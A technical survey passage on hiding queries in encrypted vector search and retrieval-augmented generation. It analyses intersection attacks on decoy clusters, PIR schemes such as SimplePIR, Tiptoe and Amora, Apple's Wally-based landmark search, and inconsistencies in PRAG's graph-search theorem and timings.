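Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that naming groups is much harder than finding them. Without known records, their attack labelled only 7.3% of medical records correctly, but the best possible names for the same groups would have raised that to 31.6%. Another version of the attack reached 35.7% when the attacker knew the categories of 0.1% of the records. These figures come from lists of individual records, so they may not apply to lists of clusters.

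An outside attacker may also be able to plant records of their choosing, because indexes take in emails and shared documents from many sources, as Rathee, Watson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Onyx*. An employee of the clinic's provider could send the clinic a letter about HIV treatment and watch which leaf gains a ciphertext soon afterwards. Whenever a later question opened that leaf, the employee would know roughly what the question was about.

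### Decoys that change and decoys that stay

The client can request extra clusters that it doesn't need. In PRAG, Li and colleagues mix these dummy requests with the real ones, and their leakage function is based on the assumption that the server cannot tell the two apart. That assumption can fail when someone repeats a question.

Researchers on anonymous communication call this problem the intersection attack, a term that *Anonymity in the Wild* (2007) credits to Berthold and others. *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (Wolinsky, Syta and Ford, 2013) gives the example of Alice, who blogs anonymously about corruption in her city. An employee of the local internet provider notes which customers are online each time a post appears. Thousands are online every time, but every customer except Alice is eventually offline when a post appears, which singles her out.

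Suppose a question needs clusters 4 and 9, and the client opens four decoys with them. In the middle column, the client draws new decoys each time. In the right-hand column, every cluster belongs to a permanent group, and the client opens the whole group whenever it needs any cluster in it. Clusters 4, 15 and 28 form one group, and clusters 9, 20 and 33 form another.

| | Fresh random decoys | Fixed groups |
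|---|---|---|
| First time | 4, 9, 13, 22, 37, 41 | 4, 9, 15, 20, 28, 33 |
| Second time | 4, 9, 11, 22, 30, 46 | 4, 9, 15, 20, 28, 33 |
| Third time | 2, 4, 9, 18, 35, 41 | 4, 9, 15, 20, 28, 33 |
| Present every time | 4, 9 | 4, 9, 15, 20, 28, 33 |

If $O_i(q)$ is the list that the server sees the $i$-th time someone asks question $q$, the candidates left after $t$ repeats are

$$R_t(q)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{t}O_i(q).$$

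If a client draws fresh decoys each time it repeats a question, the server can remove most of them by intersecting the sets of cells the client opens. Suppose the client opens 128 coarse cells, of which 16 are real and 112 are decoys drawn at random from the remaining 984. About 13 decoys remain in the intersection after the question is asked a second time, and one or two after the third. At the leaf level, with 64 decoys drawn from a million leaves, a single repeat removes nearly all of them. In Isozaki and colleagues' measurements, every leak returns to its unpadded level once the server intersects repeated questions.

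Isozaki and colleagues assume that the server can use timing, order or a session identifier to tell which two requests belong to one question and which questions are repeats. They call this a strong attacker and describe their results as an upper bound on what a realistic observer would learn. But the lists themselves make the linking easy. The real leaves in a question's narrow list always come from its broad list. Two padded narrow lists for the same question share at least 64 leaves, whereas two random lists of 128 leaves out of a million share 0.016 on average. Hiding session identifiers would therefore not stop the attack as long as each list arrives in one piece. The figures are also not an upper bound because the researchers only counted co-occurrences, without training an attacker or giving the server outside knowledge.

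Fresh decoys also protect less than one might expect when no question repeats. Isozaki and colleagues report that with random padding the server still recovers 52% of coarse neighbours on DataComp-1B and 45% on Deep1B, and the grouping stays at 0.98, although they write that such padding hides every leak from a single observation. The server can do this because it averages over 10,000 different questions. If each list contains 128 of 1,000 cells, two unrelated cells appear together about 164 times by chance, give or take about 13. Two neighbouring cells that 50 questions really opened together appear together about 200 times, which is enough to stand out.

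### When fixed decoys are the wrong choice

Research on keyword search seems to support the opposite advice, which is to distort every query afresh. Shang and colleagues tested a scheme that does this against an attack that matches patterns of co-occurring queries to patterns of co-occurring words. The attack identified about 99% of the queries under the older scheme with one fixed distortion but less than 50% under theirs, even with false matches for only 0.5% of the documents.

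The disagreement over fixed and fresh decoys depends on whether the server can recognise a repeated query. With fixed groups it easily can, so it can still count how often each question comes up. Shang and colleagues' fresh distortions make repeats hard to recognise, partly because a 0.5% false-match rate over 30,000 emails gives 150 false matches per query, more than the number of true matches for many words. Isozaki and colleagues' client adds only 64 decoy leaves to 64 real ones, far too few to disguise a repeat among a million leaves. Fresh decoys therefore do little to hide repeats, and the server can separate the real leaves from most of the decoys by finding which leaves recur across repeated queries.

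### The price of fixed groups

Isozaki and colleagues set a budget $B$, and the client opens $B$ coarse cells and $B$ leaves for every question. The client needs only 16 cells and 64 leaves, so a budget of 128 allows groups of eight cells and groups of two leaves. The table gives the results for DataComp-1B with the vectors reduced to 256 dimensions.

| Budget | Cells per group | Leaves per group | Coarse neighbours recovered | Grouping | Leaf neighbours recovered | Seconds per question |
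|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1 | 1 | 72% | 0.99 | 22% | 5.9 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 6% | 0.80 | 22% | 8.3 |
| 128 | 8 | 2 | 2% | 0.65 | 5% | 15.3 |
| 256 | 16 | 4 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.7% | 29.7 |
| 512 | 32 | 8 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.1% | 57.7 |

Hiding the coarse cells takes fewer decoys because the client needs fewer of those cells. A budget of 64 allows three decoys for each real cell but no decoy leaves. From 128 upwards, doubling the budget roughly doubles the time, since the server has to load and score everything the client opens. Accuracy stays the same because the client discards the decoys' scores. The right image is still in the top ten results for 90% of the questions.

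Reducing the vectors to 128 dimensions cuts the time at a budget of 128 from 15.3 to 6.8 seconds, but the search then finds the right image for only 79% of the questions. Searching Deep1B is faster, taking 2.2 seconds without padding, 4.9 at a budget of 128 and 14.4 at 512. But Deep1B needs more padding, because two questions that share a leaf are still 3.5 times as similar as a random pair at a budget of 128, and 1.5 times as similar at 512.

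The times in the table cover only loading and scoring, not the network or the client's decryption. The prototype stored its database in plaintext and encrypted rows during each search, which made an unpadded question take roughly 3.5 times as long. Isozaki and colleagues excluded that step by encrypting the necessary rows beforehand and saving them to disk. The resulting times are a fair estimate of how fast a finished system would answer, provided its owner can store about 142 terabytes of ciphertexts. The leakage figures are unaffected, because the client would request the same clusters either way.

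### An observer who knows about the padding

The drop from 72% to 2% probably overstates the protection. With groups of eight, a cell's seven companions appear in every list that contains it, so they take seven of the ten places for its apparent neighbours. Each true neighbour also has seven companions with the same record, so about one in eight of the three remaining places goes to a true neighbour. This comes to just under 4% of the ten places, or a little under 3% if the server also misses as many neighbours as it does without padding. The measured 2% is therefore about what we would expect if the server counted companions as neighbours.

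An observer who knows how the padding works would not make that mistake. Clusters that always open together are easy to spot, so the observer can treat each group of eight as a single unit and record which groups open together. This shows only that some cluster in one group probably lies near some cluster in another. Isozaki and colleagues say that fixed groups reduce the resolution of the leak but never remove it. How much an observer could do with this coarser map is an open question that can't be settled by counting exact neighbours.

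Results from keyword search suggest that a defence can look effective until an attack is adapted to it. In *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough*, Oya and Kerschbaum (2020) tested their attack against three published defences. Without any defence, the attack identified 37% of queries drawn from 1,000 possible keywords. The defences cut this to between 1.4% and 2.7%, but when Oya and Kerschbaum adapted the attack to each one, it identified 30%, 35% and 23%. The first two defences therefore gave little protection against the adapted attack, although they increased communication by more than 400%.

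Fixed groups have a further weakness if the observer already has a map. The 16 cells that a question needs lie close together, while their decoys are scattered. The observer can therefore look for 16 cells, one from each group, that lie close together, and the decoys will rarely form a second such set. Herrmann, Maaß and Federrath (2016), in *Evaluating the Security of a DNS Query Obfuscation Scheme*, describe the same effect in web browsing. A browser has to look up the address of every server that a page uses, about 13 on average in their data, and the scheme they studied hides each lookup among random ones. The real lookups fit together as one website, and the random ones mostly don't. Herrmann and colleagues calculated that, with each real lookup hidden among 99 random ones, the observer would be left with about five candidate sites instead of the hundred that the scheme's designers expected.

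Isozaki and colleagues note that scattered groups are the most effective at keeping the server from learning which clusters are neighbours. But if the server has already learned this some other way, for example from a year of unpadded questions, scattered groups also let it pick out the cluster a question needed most easily. Groups of neighbouring clusters would hide the exact cluster from such a server but would show it the general region every time. A clinic that chooses scattered groups should therefore pad from its first question. If it starts late, it should first rebuild and renumber its clusters so that the old log no longer matches them.

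### Hiding in a crowd

Another approach is to break up the lists. *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024) describes an Apple system in which many people search the same database. The client sends a separate request for each cluster, at a random time within a fixed period, through a service that removes its network address. It also adds fake requests, on average one or two for each real one. The server can't tell which requests belong together, so it has no lists to intersect. It sees only how many requests each cluster receives in that period, with some noise from the fake ones.

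This allows a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In Wally's tests, anything the server might observe is at most $e^{0.1}\approx1.1$ times as likely if a particular client took part as if it did not, apart from a failure probability of about one in 67 million. The bound holds even if an observer has outside knowledge, which is an advantage over fixed groups. The guarantee weakens with use. Under the simple rule that Asi and colleagues apply, the exponents add up, so after 50 periods the factor could be as high as $e^5\approx148$, although the true loss may be smaller.

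Wally also needs many clients and an anonymisation service that does not collude with the server. The tests used batches of 500,000 queries, and each client has to send more fake requests when there are fewer clients. A publisher with many subscribers could run its clinical reference this way. Requests for the clinic's own notes can't be hidden among other clients' requests, because the provider knows that they all come from the clinic.

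## Can the choice of cluster be hidden completely?

The choice of cluster can be hidden completely if the server does the same work for every question. With private information retrieval (PIR), the server processes the whole database every time, and the client's encrypted request determines which part comes back. Decoys hide the choice only partly, because the server still opens some clusters and not others.

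### Selecting a record with encrypted zeros

Suppose a server holds four records, the numbers 7, 2, 9 and 4, and a client wants the third. Without secrecy, the client could send the selection vector $(0,0,1,0)$ and the server could compute

$$7\cdot0+2\cdot0+9\cdot1+4\cdot0=9.$$

PIR does the same calculation with an encrypted selection vector. Regev's scheme, which encrypts a number $\mu$ as $c=a\cdot s+e+\Delta\mu$, is enough because the server only has to add ciphertexts and multiply them by unencrypted numbers. The toy example here uses the secret $s=37$, the scaling factor $\Delta=100$, the modulus $Q=1{,}000$ and the errors 1, −1, 2 and 0.

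| Record | Selection | Random number $a$ | Number sent $c$ | Record times $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 312 | 545 | 3,815 |
| 2 | 0 | 845 | 264 | 528 |
| 9 | 1 | 127 | 801 | 7,209 |
| 4 | 0 | 560 | 720 | 2,880 |

The last column adds up to 14,432, and the server returns this sum modulo 1,000, which is 432. The client also needs the sum of the records times $a$, which is 257 modulo 1,000. It computes $432-257\cdot37$, gets 923 modulo 1,000 and rounds to the nearest hundred. The result, 900, stands for 9, and the extra 23 is the accumulated error. The server has multiplied all four records by numbers that look random, and it cannot tell which of those numbers encrypts the 1.

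The number 257 does not depend on which record the client wants. *One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimplePIR, which uses this fact to fix the random numbers $a$ in advance. The server computes all such sums once, and the client downloads them as a "hint" that it can reuse with a fresh secret for each request.

A selection vector with one entry per record would be as long as the database. Wang and colleagues explain that SimplePIR avoids this by arranging the records in a square. If the top row holds 7 and 2 and the bottom row holds 9 and 4, the encrypted vector $(1,0)$ selects the left column and returns both 7 and 9. For a million records, the client sends 1,000 encrypted numbers and gets 1,000 back. The client receives a whole column even if it wants only one record, so it makes sense to fill each column with records that belong together,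 such as a cluster.

### Why the server has to process every record

If the server skipped record 2 when the client wanted record 3, it would sometimes also skip record 2 when the client wanted that one and return a wrong answer, because the encrypted request has to look the same whichever record the client wants. Beimel, Ishai and Malkin (2004) proved in *Reducing the Servers’ Computation in Private Information Retrieval* that servers holding only the database must do work at least proportional to its size for each request.

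A full scan can be fast. SimplePIR processes about 10 GB per second on one processor core, nearly as fast as the machine can read its memory. *From Lattices to Tensor Cores* (Sabhnani and Wu, 2026) reports 8.2 milliseconds for a 4 GB database on a graphics processor, with 688 KB of traffic and no hint to download. The 8.8 million passages that Kermarrec and colleagues use would occupy about 6.8 GB at one byte per coordinate, so scanning them at the graphics processor's rate would take around 14 milliseconds. Differences in layout and precision could change that figure considerably.

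Preprocessing can avoid the scan, but it requires storing extra data. Beimel and colleagues showed that if the servers store this data, its size multiplied by the work per request must be at least proportional to the size of the database. Schemes that store nothing on the client are mostly theoretical. *Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier scheme of this kind needed 733 TB of server storage for about 8.4 million entries and more than 137 billion reads per request, over 16,000 times the number of entries.

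Storing data on the client works better. In *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography*, Hoover, Persiano and Yeo (2026) proved a limit for schemes that use standard cryptographic tools without relying on their inner workings. If the client stores $s$ bits about a database of $n$ bits, each request needs at least on the order of $n/s$ communication or cryptographic operations, averaged over many requests. With 1 MB stored about a 1 GB database, $n/s$ is about a thousand, so the limit leaves room for large savings.

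*PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) uses these savings and replaces clusters with a table of keywords. Each word in the question points to a row that holds the embeddings of passages in which the word is prominent. The client fetches the rows through PIR in a single batch of fixed size, then ranks the embeddings itself. The fastest version took 0.098 seconds per question on 8.8 million passages over a simulated network. A passage about a "skin eruption" might never be ranked if the user asks about a "rash". The client also has to receive the whole public corpus once during preprocessing, so the method would not suit a publisher that lets customers query its clinical reference but not download it.

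Sharing a scan among several requests also saves work. Wang and colleagues merge a client's simultaneous requests into one matrix multiplication, and Beimel and colleagues showed that requests from different people can share work too.

### Tiptoe: a question in place of the one

*Tiptoe*, the 2023 search engine, extends PIR from fetching records to scoring them. The client downloads the cluster centroids in advance and finds the one nearest its question without contacting the server. It then builds a vector with one block per cluster, puts the question's embedding in the chosen block, fills the others with zeros and encrypts the whole vector. The server multiplies every stored vector by its cluster's block of the encrypted vector.

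Here is a search in cluster 2 for the question $(0.6,\,0.8)$, with three clusters of two passages each:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's vector (encrypted) | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 | |
| First passage of each cluster | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0.96 |
| Second passage of each cluster | 0.6, −0.8 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | 0.80 |

The client decrypts two scores, both from cluster 2. The server did the same arithmetic on all three clusters, but the zeros cancelled the scores from the other two. The client then uses SimplePIR to fetch the web addresses of the best matches. Henzinger and colleagues group about 880 addresses by topic into each compressed batch, so one fetch usually returns addresses for several good results.

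Every message has a fixed size and the server's replies do not affect the client's behaviour, so the question stays hidden even from a server that breaks the protocol. Such a server can still return false results, and it sees when and how often each client searches. Opening a result can also reveal the topic to anyone watching the network.

In 2023, Tiptoe used 45 servers to search about 360 million web pages in 2.7 seconds. Each query used 145 core-seconds of server computing and 56.9 MiB of traffic, and cost about $0.003 at Amazon's list prices. Henzinger and colleagues estimated that the best earlier system for private text search would have needed more than 900,000 core-seconds and 3 GiB of traffic for the same collection.

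The 2.7 seconds start when the user submits the query. Before that, the client needs a single-use "token", which takes about 38 seconds of computing on the client and 6.5 seconds to obtain from the server. The token replaces SimplePIR's hint. To get one, the client encrypts its secret under another scheme, and the server uses the encrypted secret to do most of the decryption without seeing the result. The token accounts for 42.2 MiB of the traffic. The client can prepare tokens in the background, but this step would limit how quickly someone could ask many questions in a row.

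Tiptoe's accuracy was poor. In a test on 3.2 million documents, it searched the cluster containing the right answer for only about 35% of the queries. Henzinger and colleagues write that the best result appears at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a leading non-private system. The 7.7 cannot be an ordinary average, because an answer in an unsearched cluster has no position. It seems to be the inverse of the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the answer's position and counts a missing answer as 0. Searching more clusters would improve accuracy but add substantially to the cost per query, which Kermarrec and colleagues already describe as very high.

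Henzinger and colleagues also sketch a version for private documents, in which the client encrypts the stored vectors and the server multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts. The server would then learn only the size of the corpus, but they did not build this version.

### PIR-RAG: fetching the whole cluster

Tiptoe returns only addresses, whereas *PIR-RAG* returns the text of a whole cluster in one request. Each column of its database holds the full documents of one cluster. The client encrypts a selection vector containing a single 1, then ranks the documents it receives.

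The upload is small, between 2.4 and 24 KB in the tests, because the selection vector needs only one number per cluster. The download grew from 47.6 MB to 474 MB as the collection grew. The largest collection seems to have held 5,000 documents. If so, the reply was about 95 KB per document, and downloading the whole collection unencrypted might well have taken less traffic. Encryption overhead could explain the large download. Henzinger and colleagues calculate that a result in Regev's scheme can be about 4,000 times the size of its contents, unless the client reuses the part that stays the same between requests.

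The tests compared three designs on 5,000 web documents. NDCG@10 measures how well the top ten results put the most relevant documents first, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Design | Seconds per query | NDCG@10 | Does the time include fetching the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private graph search | 12.99 | 0.901 | No |
| PIR-RAG | 16.84 | 0.799 | Yes |
| "Tiptoe-style" scoring | 23.82 | 0.513 | No |

PIR-RAG would probably be the fastest of the three if the comparison included the time the other two need to fetch documents, but nobody measured that time. The last row is also a poor guide to Tiptoe. The tested version reveals the chosen cluster to the server, which the real system does not. It also took almost 24 seconds for 5,000 documents, whereas the real system searched 360 million pages in 2.7 seconds, though on 45 servers. All three systems in the table are prototypes, and faster code could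 change their order.

PIR-RAG was designed for documents that the server can read, but its approach could also work for the clinic's encrypted notes. The server only multiplies stored numbers by encrypted ones, so the stored numbers could be ordinary ciphertexts. The server would treat these as plain numbers and would not need homomorphic multiplication of two ciphertexts. The clinic would keep the centroids, fetch a cluster of encrypted notes, and decrypt and rank them on its own computer.

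### Apple's landmark search

Apple chose a weaker guarantee so that its servers would not have to scan everything. Enhanced Visual Search, a feature of the Photos app, lets people find their pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge by typing its name, even if the pictures carry no location data. Apple describes these steps:

1. A model on the phone finds a part of the photo that may show a landmark and turns it into an embedding.
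2. The phone compares the embedding with a stored list of centroids and picks the nearest shard, a portion of Apple's landmark index.
3. The phone encrypts the embedding with BFV, a homomorphic scheme for whole numbers. It sends the ciphertext with the number of the shard through a relay, run by another company, that hides the phone's network address.
4. The server scores only the landmarks in that shard and returns the encrypted scores with the landmarks' names.
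5. The phone decrypts the scores, combines them with other clues, such as location data stored on the phone, and labels the photo.

The server can read the shard number, which could reveal roughly what the photo shows. The phone therefore also sends fake requests for other shards, and the relay prevents the server from linking requests to a phone. The index is a global list of landmarks. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* says the list is too big to fit on a phone. Apple's servers can read the list, and the photos stay on the phone, so the system does not have to protect a private corpus.

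In *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, Rishi and Mughees (2025) explain that homomorphic encryption alone was too slow. They wanted to handle tens of thousands of queries per second with less than 1 MB of traffic each. For 3.2 million documents and an assumed 10,000 processor cores, they report 909 queries per second and 17.4 MB per query for Tiptoe, and more than 25,000 queries per second and 0.56 MB per query for Wally, the protocol behind Apple's feature. Asi and colleagues simulated the Tiptoe figures because they lacked the resources to run the full system. With one cluster searched per question, both had similarly low accuracy, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.11 for Tiptoe and 0.12 for Wally.

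### Why more clients need fewer fake requests each

Wally shows the server only how many requests each cluster receives in each period. A real request adds one to its cluster's count, so the number of fake requests in each cluster has to vary enough to hide a difference of one. How much it has to vary depends on the strength of the privacy guarantee, not on how many people are searching.

The clients can therefore share the job. Suppose each of 256 clusters needs 1,000 fake requests on average, or 256,000 in all. With 10,000 clients, each sends about 26. With 500,000 clients, each sends about one every other period. The clients do not have to coordinate, because Asi and colleagues draw the fake requests from a negative binomial distribution, which splits exactly into any number of equal, independent parts. The expected number per client is proportional to

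$$\frac{K\,\Delta\,\log(1/\delta)}{U\,\varepsilon},$$

where $K$ is the number of clusters, $U$ the number of honest clients and $\Delta$ here the number of clusters each client searches per period. A smaller $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ means a stronger guarantee and more fake requests.

A fake request contains an encrypted vector of zeros, and the server processes it like any other. Each request needs fresh keys, because the server could link two requests that used the same ones. These keys make up most of the upload.

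Asi and colleagues' efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with their privacy guarantee. They describe settings under which a client's participation changes the probability of anything the server sees by a factor of at most about $e^{1/400}$ per period, or $e\approx2.7$ over 400 periods. For 256 clusters and 500,000 clients, their formula then gives more than 60 fake requests per client in each period, but one of their tables lists 0.3. The number of fake requests is inversely proportional to the exponent $\varepsilon$, here 1/400 per period, so 0.3 would fit an $\varepsilon$ about 200 times larger. With 60 fake requests for each real one, the server would search the equivalent of almost a quarter of the database, and Wally would probably lose its speed advantage over Tiptoe. Asi and colleagues also give the same failure probability, about one in 67 million, for one period and for all 400.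 Under their own rule for adding up losses, the total should be about one in 168,000.

For the deployed feature, Apple gives $\varepsilon=0.8$ for each user's photo library, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to $e^{0.8}\approx2.2$. The value of $\delta$ is $10^{-6}$ on Apple's web page but $10^{-9}$ in Rishi and Mughees' slides. With a billion users, the guarantee could fail for about a thousand people at the higher value and about one at the lower.

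The periods in Wally's tests last one to ten minutes, and some answers arrive only at the end of a period. That delay hardly matters for labelling holiday photos, but a doctor with a patient in the room can't wait ten minutes. Asi and colleagues themselves recommend Tiptoe for systems with only a few hundred users.

### Scan, cover or leak

A full scan is practical for the publisher of the clinical reference if the corpus fits into the memory of a few machines. Fake requests are an alternative only if the publisher has many subscribers who don't mind a delay.

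The clinic may not need clusters. Isozaki and colleagues' server can score up to 90,000 encrypted vectors in about six seconds. If the clinic has 10,000 notes, a similar server could score all of them in less time, and there would be no choice of cluster to hide. The clinic could then fetch the text of the best matches through PIR. Alternatively, it could keep a copy of a corpus this small on its own computer and search it there.

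A full scan becomes impractical for a very large private corpus. At the same rate, scoring all 1.39 billion of Isozaki and colleagues' vectors would take about 25 hours per question. Designers of such systems usually accept some leakage. Li and colleagues' PRAG sends each encrypted question with the number of the cluster to search. Kurilenko's system lets the server see the client's list of candidates. Kurilenko acknowledges that this is a narrower kind of privacy than cryptographers usually mean by private search, but accepts it because the system is simpler to deploy.

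## Can a graph index be searched without revealing the path?

A full scan hides where a search goes, but it takes too long on a very large private corpus. A graph index needs far fewer comparisons. However, each step of the search depends on the result of the previous one, so a server that looks up the records can follow the search even if it can't read any of them.

### A search through six notes

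Suppose the clinic's index links six notes, and the doctor asks one question about a rash and another about flu vaccination.

| Note | Links to | Score for the rash question | Score for the flu question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3, 6 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3, 5 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Both searches start at note 1 and always move to the best-scoring neighbour. For the rash question, note 2 scores higher than note 3, so the search moves to note 2, follows its links to note 4 and stops there. For the flu question, note 3 scores higher, so the search moves to note 3 and then to note 6.

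Encrypting the vectors and scores does not change these paths. The server has to look up the links of note 2 in one search and of note 3 in the other, which reveals the result of the encrypted comparison. If the search for a later question also follows the path 1, 3, 6, that question is probably about flu vaccination too.

Even before anyone asks a question, the links reveal which notes are similar, because the index links notes whose vectors are close together. A server operator who can read the links can tell that notes 3, 5 and 6 resemble one another. If the links are encrypted, the operator can still reconstruct many of them by recording the order in which searches read the notes.

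Rathee and colleagues cite an attack on graph indexes such as HNSW in which an observer worked out which vectors a search had used by seeing only which disk pages it read, even though each page held several vectors. They also cite an attack on keyword search that identified about 85% of queries after starting with about ten known ones, though keyword results may not carry over to embeddings.

### PRAG: a graph in every cluster

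PRAG, by Li and colleagues, combines both kinds of index. The client encrypts and uploads every vector. The server groups the ciphertexts into clusters and builds an HNSW graph in each one. The client then decrypts the centroids and uses them to choose clusters for each question. For each chosen cluster, a language model on the client's machine rewrites the question in several ways. The client encrypts every version and sends it with the number of the cluster to search.

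The prototype uses OpenAI embeddings, which normally means that OpenAI receives every passage and question as plain text. The client reads the retrieved passages from a local database, so the server does not see which ones they are. But a client with room for all the text could probably store the vectors too and search them itself.

PRAG has two modes. In the first, the server searches the graph without the client's help. In the second, the client decrypts the scores at each step and tells the server where to search next. Li and colleagues tested both on 100,000 samples from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions and source texts.

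| | Without client help | With client help |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per question | 1.29 | 7.91 |
| Recall@10 | 72.45% | 74.45% |
| Data exchanged per question | 4.1 MB | 78.5 MB |

The client's choices are exact, apart from a little CKKS noise, but they raise recall by only two percentage points. Most of the missing quarter of recall must therefore have another cause, such as the choice of clusters or the graph settings. Li and colleagues write that the second mode matches ordinary search, but they give no recall figure for the same index without encryption.

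### The missing step in the first mode

Without the client's help, the server has to choose the next note from encrypted scores. PRAG converts the scores $s_k$ of the neighbours into encrypted weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, with larger weights for closer neighbours. The next position in the graph is then a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors $v_k$:

$$\text{next position}=\sum_k w_k\,v_k.$$

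In the six-note example, the server might give note 2 a weight of 0.9 and note 3 a weight of 0.1. The average is then $0.9\,v_2+0.1\,v_3$, a point close to note 2. To continue the search, the server needs the links of a particular note. The average has no links because it is not a note, and the server cannot detect that it is close to note 2.

Li and colleagues give this rule for inserting a record, and the server builds each graph the same way. They don't explain, in the protocol or its appendix, how the server finds the neighbours of an encrypted average. They also don't explain how it can return the numbers of the closest records during a search when the scores are encrypted. The same problem appears earlier, in the clustering, where each vector belongs to every cluster with some encrypted weight, yet the server then builds a graph from the vectors "assigned" to each cluster.

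The server could combine the link lists of all the notes, using encrypted weights close to 0 or 1, and keep the result encrypted. It would then have to process every note at every step, which a graph is meant to avoid. Li and colleagues have published the prototype's source code, so readers can check how it handles this step. The method affects how to interpret the 1.29 seconds, because a program that tracked the real note unencrypted would run much faster than one that kept every choice encrypted.

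The timings also look inconsistent. Li and colleagues count on the order of a hundred encrypted dot products each for answering a question and inserting a record, yet a question takes 1.29 seconds and an insertion takes 7.28 milliseconds, about 180 times less. In the second mode, an insertion takes 5.44 milliseconds, even though the server and client have to exchange messages at every layer of the graph. Most internet connections are too slow for that, so the figure probably leaves out network delay.

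The second mode does not need the missing step, because the client tells the server which note comes next. This also reveals the path to the server, and Li and colleagues accept that the server learns which neighbours the client preferred.

### PRAG's defence and its theorem

PRAG tries to obscure the paths by having the client request dummy walks through random clusters and pad the real walks to a fixed length. After a set number of questions, called an epoch, the system also re-encrypts the corpus and rebuilds the clusters and graphs, so that the server cannot keep adding to what it learned from earlier walks.

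To test this, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who watches the walks for 10,000 questions and tries to reconstruct the links. They also prove a theorem about the attacker's "advantage" in reconstructing the graph. If the attacker sees $Q_E$ questions in an epoch, the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ has $|\mathcal{D}|$ records and the client adds $\rho$ dummy walks per real walk, then

$$\text{advantage}\le\frac{Q_E}{(1+\rho)\,|\mathcal{D}|}+\text{a negligible term}.$$

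For 10,000 questions, 100,000 records and no dummies, the bound is 10%. The next table compares the bound with the share of links that the simulated attacker recovered.

| Dummy walks per real walk | Questions per epoch | Links recovered | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No re-encryption | 34.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | No re-encryption | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | No re-encryption | 11.5% | 8.3% |
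| 0.3 | No re-encryption | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | No re-encryption | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 5,000 | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 2,000 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |

If "advantage" means the share of links recovered, eight of the ten measurements exceed the proven maximum. But Li and colleagues never define the term, and the proof in their appendix instead bounds the number of times an attacker can expect to see a particular link. The measurements therefore don't strictly refute the theorem, but on this reading the theorem doesn't limit how many links an attacker can recover. Li and colleagues still use it to choose the length of an epoch and describe the attack results as consistent with it.

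The proof of the bound on sightings also has two flaws. It assumes that a random question uses any given link with probability at most $1/|\mathcal{D}|$, but links near the starting point are used far more often. In the six-note graph, every search that leaves note 1 uses one of its two links, so at least one of them is used in at least half of these searches, rather than the assumed maximum of a sixth. The proof also divides by $1+\rho$ to account for dummy walks, but these add false sightings without removing any true ones.

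The evidence for the defence therefore comes from the simulation. With both measures in place, the attacker recovered 1.1% of the links, down from 34.7%, and 83.5% of the links it inferred were false. However, Li and colleagues do not say that they adapted the attack to the dummies. Real walks keep returning to the busy links near the starting point, so an attacker who looked for this pattern could probably discard many of the dummies.

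The simulated attacker also knows less than PRAG's server. The attacker only sees the walks, but the server builds the graphs and looks up neighbours, so the server must be able to read the links unless another mechanism hides them. Li and colleagues write that updates can reveal how nearby records connect, but their leakage function does not include this.

The paper lists the slowdown from re-encryption alone as zero, which ignores the work of rebuilding the index. Setting up the index took 398 seconds in the first mode, so repeating this after every 1,000 questions would add about 0.4 seconds per question. The proof also requires fresh keys for each epoch, so the client would have to encrypt and upload the whole corpus again.

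### Fetching the graph through PIR

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets the client walk the graph without showing the server the path. In Pacmann, the client fetches one record at a time, containing a vector and its list of links, then computes the distances and chooses the next record. The main drawback, according to Wang and colleagues, is that each private request returns only one record. Pacmann's PIR scheme also requires the client to download the entire database during preparation, which is 26 GB for the 8.8 million web passages of MS MARCO. This download requirement rules the scheme out for the publisher of the clinical reference.

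Wang and colleagues' own system, Amora, gets more out of each request. It divides the graph into partitions of closely linked records and stores the vectors separately from the links. A search works as follows:

1. The client compares the question with the centroids of the partitions, which it downloaded in advance, and picks the nearest partition.
2. It sends an encrypted request built like Tiptoe's, and the server returns encrypted scores for the whole partition.
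3. The client decrypts the scores, chooses the most promising records and fetches their links through an ordinary PIR request.
4. Some links lead to other partitions. The client requests scores for the nearest of these partitions and repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times.

Storing vectors and links separately reduces traffic because the search needs scores for many records but links for only a few. When Wang and colleagues stored each record's vector and links together, reaching the same accuracy took 25 to 161 times as much traffic.

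Amora behaves more like a clustered search than its description as a graph search suggests. For MS MARCO, it uses 107 partitions of about 82,000 passages each. With the published settings, the client can request scores for up to nine partitions, or about 740,000 passages, which is about 8% of the corpus. An ordinary graph search scores a tiny fraction of that number. The graph's links help the client choose partitions. Amora is more accurate than Tiptoe, but this is weak evidence that graphs work better than clusters, because Amora also scores far more passages.

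If the client needs fewer requests than usual, it sends dummy requests to make up the difference. The intersection attack on decoy clusters doesn't work here, because PIR hides which partition each request concerns. The server can still measure how long the client takes between rounds. Wang and colleagues leave this out of their threat model and suggest padding the client's work to a fixed duration.

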